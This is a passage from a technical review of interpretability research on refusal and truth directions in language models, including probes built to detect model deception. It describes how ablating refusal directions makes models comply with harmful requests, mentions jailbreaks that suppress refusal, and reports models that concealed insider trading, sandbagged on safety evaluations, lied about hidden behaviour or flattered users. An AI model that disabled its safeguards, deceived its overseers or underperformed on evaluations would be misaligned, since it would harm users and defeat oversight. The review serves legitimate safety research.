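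Two further findings support separating harmfulness from refusal. Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness direction varies with the type of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. Also, some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. On jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, a detector based on Qwen2's harmfulness signal identified 75% of the prompts, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, identified 17.8%. The jailbreak results are better evidence than the test with "Certainly" and "No", because they don't depend on how we interpret "No". *HARC* (2026) also treats the two directions as distinct, and trains models to couple them as a defence.

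Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested whether OLMo 3 7B draws on broad moral information when it refuses or only on a narrow signal of harm. He swapped progressively larger parts of the moral content represented by three directions between matched pairs of requests. The more he swapped, the more the model's moral judgments changed, but its refusals changed no more than when he swapped a single harm direction. About three-quarters of what drives refusal lay outside the moral directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal depended on broader moral content, so the OLMo result is not a general rule.

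Reblitz-Richardson also found that, at the token just before the answer, activations in the four models he examined vary along only 8 to 15 effective dimensions, not thousands. Unrelated directions can have a high cosine similarity in so small a space. In three of the models, the 95th percentile of chance similarities was between 0.41 and 0.51, far above the chance level in the full space. The similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 among the 11 refusal directions come from the same kind of position, so they may partly reflect the small number of dimensions, as well as the shared harmless average.

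### Declining to answer an unknown question

A model can also decline because it lacks the answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3 1.7B on 784 factual questions, many of them about events after the end of its training data. The model answered 30% correctly, declined 19% and answered the other 51% incorrectly. A linear probe on the activations before the first word of the response was better than any prediction from the question's wording at distinguishing whether the model would decline or answer incorrectly.

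The weights of this probe and the difference in means between declined and wrongly answered questions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.46 (an angle of 63 degrees), although both are standard estimates of the refusal direction and came from the same data and layer. Marks and Tegmark's condition for trusting a difference in means did not hold here. Every question that the model declined was about a recent event, so the difference in means also reflected topic and recency.

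Kazei then compared the probe's direction with two others, one from an SAE latent and one optimised to produce the opening words of a refusal. The three were between 50 and 81 degrees apart. Pushing an activation along any of them made the model begin most of its formerly wrong answers with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only about a third of these answers became real refusals. In the rest, the model still went on to answer. Placing the opening words in the model's output without changing the activations had the same result.

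Three quite different vectors all raised the probability of the same first word. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left nearly all correct answers intact. The direction controls how the answer opens, not whether the model has the fact. These tests used 30 questions per group and intervened in the last layer, where a vector acts almost directly on the choice of word. Directions from the middle layers may work differently. Kazei did not test whether any of the three vectors matches the direction for harmful requests.

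### How can several directions each be necessary?

Two directions can both be indispensable to refusal, even if removing just one of them stops it. For example, a model might refuse whenever the sum of its projections onto two perpendicular directions is greater than 5. If each projection is 4, removing either direction lowers the sum from 8 to 4, and the model no longer refuses.

| Request and intervention | First projection | Second projection | Sum | Outcome |
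|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no intervention | 3 | 3 | 6 | refuses |
| Harmful, first direction ablated | 0 | 3 | 3 | complies |
| Harmful, second direction ablated | 3 | 0 | 3 | complies |
| Harmless, no intervention | 1 | 1 | 2 | complies |
| Harmless, 4 added along the first | 5 | 1 | 6 | refuses |
| Harmless, 4 added along the second | 1 | 5 | 6 | refuses |
| Very harmful, first direction ablated | 0 | 6 | 6 | refuses |
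| Very harmful, both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | complies |

For an ordinary harmful request, ablating either direction stops the refusal, so each is necessary. Adding either direction to a harmless request causes a refusal, so each is sufficient. Every non-negative combination of the two also passes both tests, so this model has a two-dimensional concept cone. But its behaviour depends only on the sum of the activation's components along the two directions, which is a projection onto one direction, the diagonal between them. The difference in means between harmful and harmless requests lies exactly along that diagonal.

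The example also reproduces the additive effect in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating one of the two directions is not enough to prevent refusal of the very harmful request, but ablating both is. A cone, or a set of representationally independent directions, is therefore compatible with control through one quantity. Independence rules out a chain, in which the first direction matters only because later layers use it to write the second, but it still allows several separate signals to feed one decision.

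In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to refuse jailbreaks and studied how its activations shifted. One dominant direction governed refusal. Smaller directions at right angles to it represented features such as role play and hypothetical stories, and these promoted or suppressed the dominant direction. Changing a smaller direction can therefore change whether the model refuses, but it does so through its effect on the dominant direction.

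Showing that control itself has several dimensions requires an intervention that stops one kind of refusal but not another. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably induces a behaviour when added and suppresses it when ablated, with little gain from using more. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

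For harmful requests, one dimension was enough to control refusal in both models. Three ways of computing the direction all worked in Qwen, and two of the three worked in Llama, so several distinct vectors could each control refusal on their own, as we would expect from the toy example.

Ablating the direction for harmful requests had little effect on refusals, however, when an instruction told the model to refuse everything, including harmless questions. This may help explain why Llama 2 refused again after ablation when a system prompt ordered it to avoid harmful content. Following an order to refuse seems partly separate from refusing without being told to. The newer models don't fully match Llama 2, though. After ablation, they still refused when told to refuse everything, but not when briefly told to decline harmful requests.

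Wang, Miehling and colleagues also tried to control these ordered refusals with directions computed specifically for them. Ablating as many as five did little in Llama, and in Qwen it changed the refusals but also damaged the text. The researchers infer that ordered refusal has a much richer geometry. A simpler explanation is that they used the wrong five directions, in which case a single better-chosen one might still work. They computed the directions for harmful requests from prompts, but the directions for ordered refusals from finished responses, which may capture the wording of a refusal more than the decision that precedes it.

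The evidence so far suggests that the decision whether to refuse a harmful request is close to one-dimensional, though many vectors can influence it. Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) found that ablating a single direction becomes less effective as models grow in the Qwen 3 family, whose models write out their reasoning before they answer. With the difference-in-means direction ablated, the 1.7B model complied with 80% of harmful requests and the 4B model with 51%, but the 8B and 14B models complied with only 7% and 6%. Removing several directions together was far more effective on the 8B model, but the 14B model still refused most requests.

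Size can't be the whole explanation, because the same ablation produced 65% compliance in Qwen2.5 7B, an older model of similar size that does not write out its reasoning. Written reasoning may give a larger model a second chance to refuse, as Yang, Meier and colleagues found in another reasoning model. That complexity would differ from a cone's, because part of the cause would be in the text the model has already written.

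The extra directions also did not behave like refusal directions when Winninger added them to the 8B model's activations. The main direction induced refusal of harmless requests. The second did so occasionally before the output turned to nonsense, and the other three had little or no effect. By the two-property test, the extra directions would not belong to a concept cone. Winninger leaves open whether this reflects the model or an implementation error, and cautions that compliance scores depend heavily on the grading model.

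## Do models represent true and false statements along one direction?

Researchers can test a refusal direction by counting refusals, but a model can process a false statement without any visible sign that it is false. Researchers studying truth directions therefore began with probes, and only later tested whether the directions they found affect a model's answers.

### The first truth probes

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones, using 6,084 statements on six topics, such as animals, cities and chemical elements. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, using activations from five layers between the middle and the end of a 32-layer model. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023),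 and their probes classified 69% to 88% of the statements correctly, depending on the topic and layer. These results showed that activations carry information about truth. They did not show that the information lies along one direction, because the probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers.

A probe that needs labels can only learn from questions that people can already answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoided labels with a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They wrote each yes-no question in two versions, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No", so that exactly one version was true. From the activations of each version they subtracted that version's average, to remove the difference between the two words. They then trained a linear probe to give the two versions probabilities p₊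 and p₋ that minimise

loss = (p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises a probability of 0.5 for both. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used labels to decide this when they scored the probe.

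Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. GPT-J, the only model with the same general design as today's chat models, had the lowest CCS score, 61.7%. When the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, and the test may not show that CCS detects what the model represents rather than what it writes.

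In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used questions from TruthfulQA to train a linear probe on the output of each attention head in LLaMA 7B. The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy. They then shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes in a direction associated with true answers while the model wrote its response. The method raised the combined truthfulness and informativeness score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

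The gain depended on the direction used. Steering LLaMA 7B along the difference in means raised its score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the probe's weights raised it to 34.8%, the CCS direction to 33.4% and a random direction to 31.2%. Stronger steering also made the model answer "I have no comment" more often. TruthfulQA counts that answer as truthful, so part of the gain in truthfulness, measured alone, can come from the model declining to answer.

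### Statements containing "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann found that the early probes failed on negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" in place of "The earth orbits the sun". Supervised probes classified 81% to 83% of the original facts correctly, but only 37% to 41% of the negated ones. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

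A probe that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%. These probes scored 37%, so they must have learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

CCS failed differently, by learning to detect the word "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann paired each statement with its negation, accuracy was 50% to 57%, and 50% is the lowest score possible under this scoring method. At the last layer, the probe gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each group was true. A probe that gives 1 to every plain statement and 0 to every negated one has a CCS loss of zero, so training doesn't penalize this behavior. Subtracting each group's average should have made it harder to learn, because a linear probe can't cleanly separate two groups with the same average. But these figures come from a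 small neural network, which can.

More training examples with "not" might fix this error, but Levinstein and Herrmann also have a more general objection. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear, and most such statements are also widely believed and easy to verify. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would do equally well on them. The consistency requirement in CCS doesn't rule out such a probe, because the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed also adds up to 1 with the probability that it isn't.

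### Separating truth from plausibility

Marks and Tegmark designed their study of Llama 2 around the problem with "not". They used fixed templates to write simple statements that locate cities ("The city of [city] is in [country]"), translate Spanish words, or compare two numbers. In other datasets, they negated these statements or joined two of them with "and" or "or". For the false statements about cities, they drew countries in proportion to how often each appears in the true statements, because otherwise statements ending in "China" might have been true more often than not.

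Plausibility is harder to rule out, since base models are trained only to predict likely text. For plain city statements, truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability that Llama 2 70B assigns to the statement. For negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because France is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that works on both kinds can't be measuring probability alone. As a further control, Marks and Tegmark built a "likely" dataset of 10,000 passages that make no factual claim, such as fragments of programming questions. Each passage ends in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely.

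They then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another, to find where the model stores a statement's truth. Their prompt gave one statement labelled TRUE and one labelled FALSE, followed by the unlabelled statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They also ran the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the answer towards TRUE.

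Copying had a large effect at the city name, as expected, and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. It also had a large effect at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, where Marks and Tegmark infer that the model gathers information about the whole statement, including whether it is true. In the 70B model, they saw this pattern for city statements but not for Spanish translations, so the location is not entirely fixed.

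Next they plotted the activations at the full stop along the directions in which they vary most. In the 7B model, comparisons of numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13B model, true and false comparisons separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, both kinds separated along the same direction. Larger models therefore seem to use one truth direction for more kinds of statement. Probes trained only on both kinds of number comparison support this, as they classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in the 13B and 70B models.

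A similar change happens across the layers of the 13B model. In early layers, the direction that separates true from false city statements is opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions are at right angles around layer 12 and point the same way in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like "close association", which links Beijing with China whether or not the sentence contains "not". A probe that learned this feature would do worse than chance on negated statements, as the supervised probes of Levinstein and Herrmann did.

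### Why the best classifier can be the wrong direction

If logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel an overlapping feature, we would expect the advantage that Li and colleagues found for the difference in means. For example, truth might move a two-dimensional activation by (1, 0) and falsehood by (−1, 0), while an irrelevant feature moves it by (3, 4) when present and (−3, −4) when absent.

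| Statement | Activation | Projection onto the difference in means, (1, 0) | Projection onto the logistic regression direction, (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, feature present | (4, 4) | 4 | 0.8 |
| True, feature absent | (−2, −4) | −2 | 0.8 |
| False, feature present | (2, 4) | 2 | −0.8 |
| False, feature absent | (−4, −4) | −4 | −0.8 |

With a threshold of 0, logistic regression classifies all four statements correctly, while the difference in means misclassifies two. But the difference in means works better for steering. Adding it, (2, 0), to the false statement at (2, 4) gives (4, 4), which is the statement's true counterpart. The corresponding step along the logistic regression direction is 1.6 units long and ends at (3.28, 3.04). There is no true statement at that point, because the step also changes the irrelevant feature.

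Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probing keeps the two jobs apart. It uses the difference in means, θ, as the direction for interventions, and corrects for overlapping features only when it classifies:

p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the components of an activation vary together within each class, and σ converts the result into a probability. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ tilts the boundary between true and false much as logistic regression does, without changing θ. The probes omit this correction on datasets unlike the training data, where the covariance may be different. Even so, mass-mean probes did worse than logistic regression only in the 7B model.

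### Making a model label false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark compared the directions by their effect on Llama 2's answers when it was asked to label Spanish translations as TRUE or FALSE. They added each direction to the activations around the end of false statements and subtracted it from those around the end of true ones. They scaled each direction so that adding it would change its own probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one.

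They report the result as a normalised indirect effect (NIE). With D for the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over statements, the effect for false statements is

NIE = (D for false statements after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An NIE of 0 means that steering changed nothing, and an NIE of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. For example, if D is −0.5 for false statements and 0.5 for true ones, and steering raises D for false statements to 0.2, the NIE is 0.7.

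| Training data for the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mass-mean | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| City statements and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" statements | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| "Likely" dataset | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

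In the 13B model, a mass-mean direction computed only from city statements has an NIE of 0.77 on Spanish translations, while the logistic regression direction from the same data has an NIE of 0.13. Both classify the translations about equally well, so classification accuracy is a poor guide to which direction will steer the model. The mass-mean direction's advantage is much smaller in the 70B model, where the logistic regression direction from city statements is better at making the model treat true statements as false (0.99 against 0.89).

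The last row is surprising because the "likely" direction has an NIE of 0.70 in the 13B model, even though it comes from text with no factual claims and classifies truth worse than chance on some datasets. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish set. Steering towards "likely text" might therefore make the model answer TRUE without affecting any representation of truth.

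That explanation is reasonable, but it also weakens the main result. If a plausibility direction scores 0.70, a score of 0.77 on the same statements can't show that the city direction represents truth rather than plausibility. The opposite intervention, making true statements look false, distinguishes them better. The city direction scores 0.90 in the 13B model and 0.89 in the 70B model, while the "likely" direction scores 0.54 and 0.27. Negated statements would have been a stronger test, because truth and probability are negatively correlated in them.

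The difference in means does not always steer better than logistic regression. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods in Llama 3.1 8B. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and recognition of high-stakes situations, while the difference in means was better at steering them. For sycophancy, the results were reversed.

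### A second direction for negated statements

Marks and Tegmark showed that training on both plain and negated statements helps a probe generalise, which left open whether the model has one truth direction or a separate one for each kind of statement. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that it has two directions, which every statement uses. They approximate the activation of a statement as

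x ≈ m + τ·g + τ·p·s

where m is the average activation for that topic and sentence type, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g is a general truth direction. The direction s is sensitive to negation, and points towards "true" for plain statements and towards "false" for negated ones.

The product τ·p is +1 exactly when the statement would be true with any "not" deleted. So s behaves like Marks and Tegmark's "close association" and is positive for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

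A probe trained only on plain statements can't separate g from s, so it learns their sum. Its performance on negated statements depends on whether g or s is longer. The table gives the dot product of g + s with each statement's activation minus m, assuming g and s are at right angles.

| Statement | Signs of g and s | Score if g has length 1 and s has length 2 | Score if both have length 1 | Score if g has length 2 and s has length 1 |
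|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | + and + | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | − and − | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | + and − | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | − and + | 3 | 0 | −3 |

The probe classifies plain statements correctly in every case. On negated statements, it swaps true and false when s is longer than g, fails to separate them when s and g are equally long, and classifies them correctly when g is longer. These three cases match the opposite, perpendicular and shared axes that Marks and Tegmark saw at successive layers.

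Bürger and colleagues tested the proposal at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B Instruct with statements on six topics. They estimated g and s from five topics and tested them on the sixth. The general direction g classified both plain and negated statements well, while s was accurate on plain statements and almost always wrong on negated ones. When they added statements with "and" or "or", two dimensions still captured most of the variation related to truth, and there was no clear third dimension. They found the same structure in Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B and the base version of Llama 3 8B.

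So one direction, g, is enough to classify these statements, and the second mainly explains why a probe trained on plain statements finds the wrong direction. However, a classifier based on g reached 94% accuracy on unseen topics but only 75% on statements with "and" or "or", which it had not seen in training. After the researchers removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true city statements from false ones, so the model must also have features that correlate with truth only within one topic.

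### How truth directions change with the layer and the task

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer per model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a new probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Probes trained on plain city statements were nearly perfect on other plain statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, however, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both plain and negated statements.

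The lengths of g and s explain the change. At layer 7, s accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and g for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues chose, each accounted for about 33%. After that, g's share became the larger one and s's shrank. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how it represents truth. These results suggest that the model first computes whether the city and country belong together, and takes the "not" into account some layers later.

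This account does not explain the original failure on negated statements, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed roughly the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, where g should have dominated. They used an older base model, a more flexible probe and less uniform statements, and any of these differences could have caused the failure.

For simple facts, the evidence favours a single truth direction in the later layers. Poulis and colleagues found that it doesn't extend to statements that require the model to keep track of intermediate results. They wrote statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, so there was some information about their truth in the model's activations, but probes trained on simple facts did much worse on them. Performance began to fall with lists of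 only three cities.

Arithmetic gave a similar result. Truth became readable in much later layers for arithmetic than for facts, and only equations with a single operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, separated clearly into true and false. A probe trained on those equations transferred well to city statements at layer 25, with an average AUROC of 0.96. But probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. Equations with more operations are also longer, so length may explain some of the decline.

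The direction also depends on the prompt. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each simple factual statement, the new probe directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones. The angle alone is weak evidence, because two good classifiers can point in different directions even when the underlying feature is the same, as the logistic regression example shows. Transfer is better evidence, and at some layers probes trained without the question did much worse on prompts that included it. But when both the training and test prompts included the question, probes trained on one-operation equations classified the simple factual statements almost perfectly.

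All four models in this study have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Marks and Tegmark found that the shared axis covers more kinds of statement in larger models, so a 70B model might do better on counting and arithmetic. Poulis and colleagues also did not steer along any of their directions, so their results show what a probe can detect at each layer but do not show which of these directions the model uses when it answers.

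## Does a truth direction also detect lies, flattery and role play?

The truth probes described so far were trained on statements that people had labelled true or false. A model also produces false statements when it lies, flatters its user or plays a character, and a direction that detected those would be far more useful than one that only checks simple facts, such as geography. Whether a truth direction can do this depends on what it tracks, and we can't determine that by testing it on simple facts.

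### False statements and lies

A model that gives the wrong date for a battle because it learned that date in training has made an honest mistake, usually called a hallucination. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of a lie: a false statement that the model makes while believing it to be false. Everyday usage also requires an intent to deceive. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false even if they happen to be true. The date of the Battle of Hastings, 1066, illustrates four cases.

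| Date the model believes | Date the model states | Is the statement false? | Does the model represent it as false? | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1066 | 1066 | no | no | honest and correct |
| 1067 | 1067 | yes | no | honest mistake |
| 1066 | 1067 | yes | yes | lie |
| 1067 | 1066 | no | yes | knowing falsehood that happens to be true |

Models rarely represent well-known facts incorrectly, so on statements about those facts, a probe that detects false statements would score about the same as one that detects statements the model represents as false.

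"Belief" also needs a working definition. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation has already established it, the model says it once any pressure to say otherwise is gone, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it. A reader can spot the lie from the transcript only in the first case. All three are proxies for belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

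### Probes for strategic deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe to detect the intention to deceive rather than truth. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and another tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers used the same factual sentence as the model's reply to both prompts, then trained logistic regression to predict from the activations which prompt the model had been given.

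The researchers left out the last five tokens of each reply, so the sentence breaks off before it becomes true or false, at something like "The blue whale is the". The remaining words are the same in both classes, so the probe can only distinguish them by the effect of the instruction. To score a new response, the researchers averaged the probe's output over the response's tokens.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 both on transcripts where the model concealed insider trading and on transcripts where it deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried differences in means and SAE latents. Bajwa and Poesio report that logistic regression was best at telling deceptive responses from unrelated text, but that the methods differed little at telling deceptive responses from honest ones.

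The original work also reported that the probe caught 96% of the lies in a role-play dataset, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of each response's average. When they set it from the averages, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

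The method also works less well in other settings. In Gemma 2 9B it had an AUROC of 0.518 on sandbagging, and 0.374 on questions that pressured the model to misstate a fact it could otherwise state correctly. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 variants of the probe and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. Across ten datasets, the original wording averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Using the best prompt for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because they chose those prompts after seeing the results. They also note that earlier tests found such probes often flag fiction and harmless role play, which isn't surprising because both training prompts begin with "Pretend".

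Cooney and colleagues then tested the probe on 13 models that they had trained to lie about a hidden behaviour. One kind, for example, assumes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52 on these models, compared with 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the probe flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, and chance is 0.5. The probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the activations still contained some information about lying but the threshold was in the wrong place. Training may not be the cause, because the probe also did poorly when a prompt alone produced the denials about gender.

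### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked how well a probe trained on one kind of truth works on others. They propose that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from one that works for every kind of truth to ones that work for only a single kind. Their main dataset covers five kinds.

| Kind of truth | True example | False example |
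|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Calling honest testimony to a jury "not wrong" | Calling it "wrong" |

The researchers also built a dataset of sycophantic lies. They first asked the model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions with no context, to find its own answers. Then they asked again, adding an invented biography of the user, such as a Stanford physics professor, and the answer the user thought was right. If the model dropped its own answer for the user's, they counted the reply as a lie. Llama 3.3 70B did this 8.5% of the time. Each lie has a matching honest example with the same question and biography, in which the user suggests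 the answer the model had already given on its own. The model agrees with the user in both, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

In the expectation-inverted dataset, the user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement follows as the model's reply. The researchers label false statements honest because the user expects them, and true statements lies because they go against the request.

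In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained and tested on the same domain had AUROCs above 0.95. Probes also transferred well among the five kinds of truth; for example, one trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But they scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. Still, a single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

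The two failures should be interpreted differently, because the true statements in the expectation-inverted set aren't lies by the definition that Cooney and colleagues use. A probe that tracked only what the model represents as false would rank this set backwards, with an AUROC near 0, while one that tracked whether the reply does what the user asked would score near 1. A score of 0.55 suggests that the probe tracks both to some degree. A probe that does well on both this set and ordinary facts can't be tracking truth alone. In the factual datasets, the user asks for a fact, so a true statement also fits the request. The all-domain probe may have learned something closer to whether the reply fits the request.

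The sycophantic set raises a different doubt, because someone who changes their answer when a physics professor disagrees may have been persuaded and not be lying. If the model was persuaded, it would represent neither reply as false, and a truth probe should score 0.5. Ying and colleagues partly address this by keeping only questions that the model was originally confident about or, in another version, answered correctly, and the results were much the same. A probe trained on the sycophantic examples also separates them almost perfectly, so the activations do differ. The difference could represent lying, or just a conflict between the user's answer and the model's own.

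### Why failed transfer proves little

The all-domain probe's success shows that all the labels share a direction, even though training on one domain at a time doesn't find it. Training on one domain can instead find a mixture of a general direction and one specific to that domain. The domain-specific part may ruin the probe's performance elsewhere, as the negation-sensitive direction did for probes trained on plain statements. A score of 0.55 therefore doesn't show that flattery and factual error have nothing in common inside the model.

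Good transfer doesn't rule out local directions, which work in only one domain, either. To find them, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. After removing the shared directions, they trained a separate probe on each domain. These probes still did well on their own domain but were near chance on the others. The procedure removes whatever the domains share before it looks for local directions, so it was bound to favour directions that don't transfer, but it didn't guarantee that any accurate ones would be left.

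In another experiment, the researchers erased everything that a linear probe could use to tell true from false in one domain, then trained new probes on the other domains. The new probes still worked perfectly on their own domains, but transferred well to some domains and failed on others, depending on what had been erased. This pattern is hard to explain with one universal direction plus one specific to each domain. It suggests that some directions are shared by only some of the domains.

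### Comparing probes on the data they will meet

The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes can be misleading, because it counts every dimension equally. Activations in Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 dimensions, but in these datasets they vary along fewer than 100 in practice. Two probes can disagree completely about dimensions in which nothing varies and still give every statement nearly the same score. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data. For probes with weights a and b, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity is

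cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

Take the probes a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3), and test data whose two components vary independently, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The ordinary cosine ignores the variances:

(1·1 + 3·(−3)) / (√10 · √10) = −8/10 = −0.8

The Mahalanobis cosine multiplies each component's contribution by its variance:

(1·1·1 + 3·(−3)·0.01) / (√1.09 · √1.09) = 0.91/1.09 ≈ 0.83

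The probes a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions, but they almost agree on this data because their scores have the same sign on typical activations. For example, a scores (1, 0.1) at 1.3 and b scores it at 0.7. For (−1, 0.1), the scores are −0.7 and −1.3.

Across pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis cosine between two probes accounted for 98% of the variation in how well one transferred to the other's domain, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This strong result is less surprising given that the Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on that domain and is nearly perfect there, so any probe whose scores closely match its scores must also do well. The measure is a good explanation of why transfer succeeds or fails, and a better guide than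 the ordinary cosine. But a developer can't use it to predict how a probe will handle an unfamiliar kind of lie, because calculating it requires a probe already trained on that kind.

### Steering, and the effect of post-training

The general direction was good for detection but not for steering. Ying and colleagues added truth directions at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and asked it 1,024 factual questions. They measured the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, the domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05, which increased the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduced the odds by about 7%.

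These effects were small and mostly changed how confident the model was in answers it already favoured. The test also suits directions taken from factual statements. The direction specific to sycophantic lying did even more harm than the general one, which had partly come from the same sycophantic examples. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of local ones, useful to an observer but not used by the model itself.

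They also found that probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. In the 8B model the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Post-training seems to make a model represent sycophantic lies less like other kinds of falsehood. In the Qwen2.5 models the same change appeared only when the researchers trained the probes with stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights more heavily.

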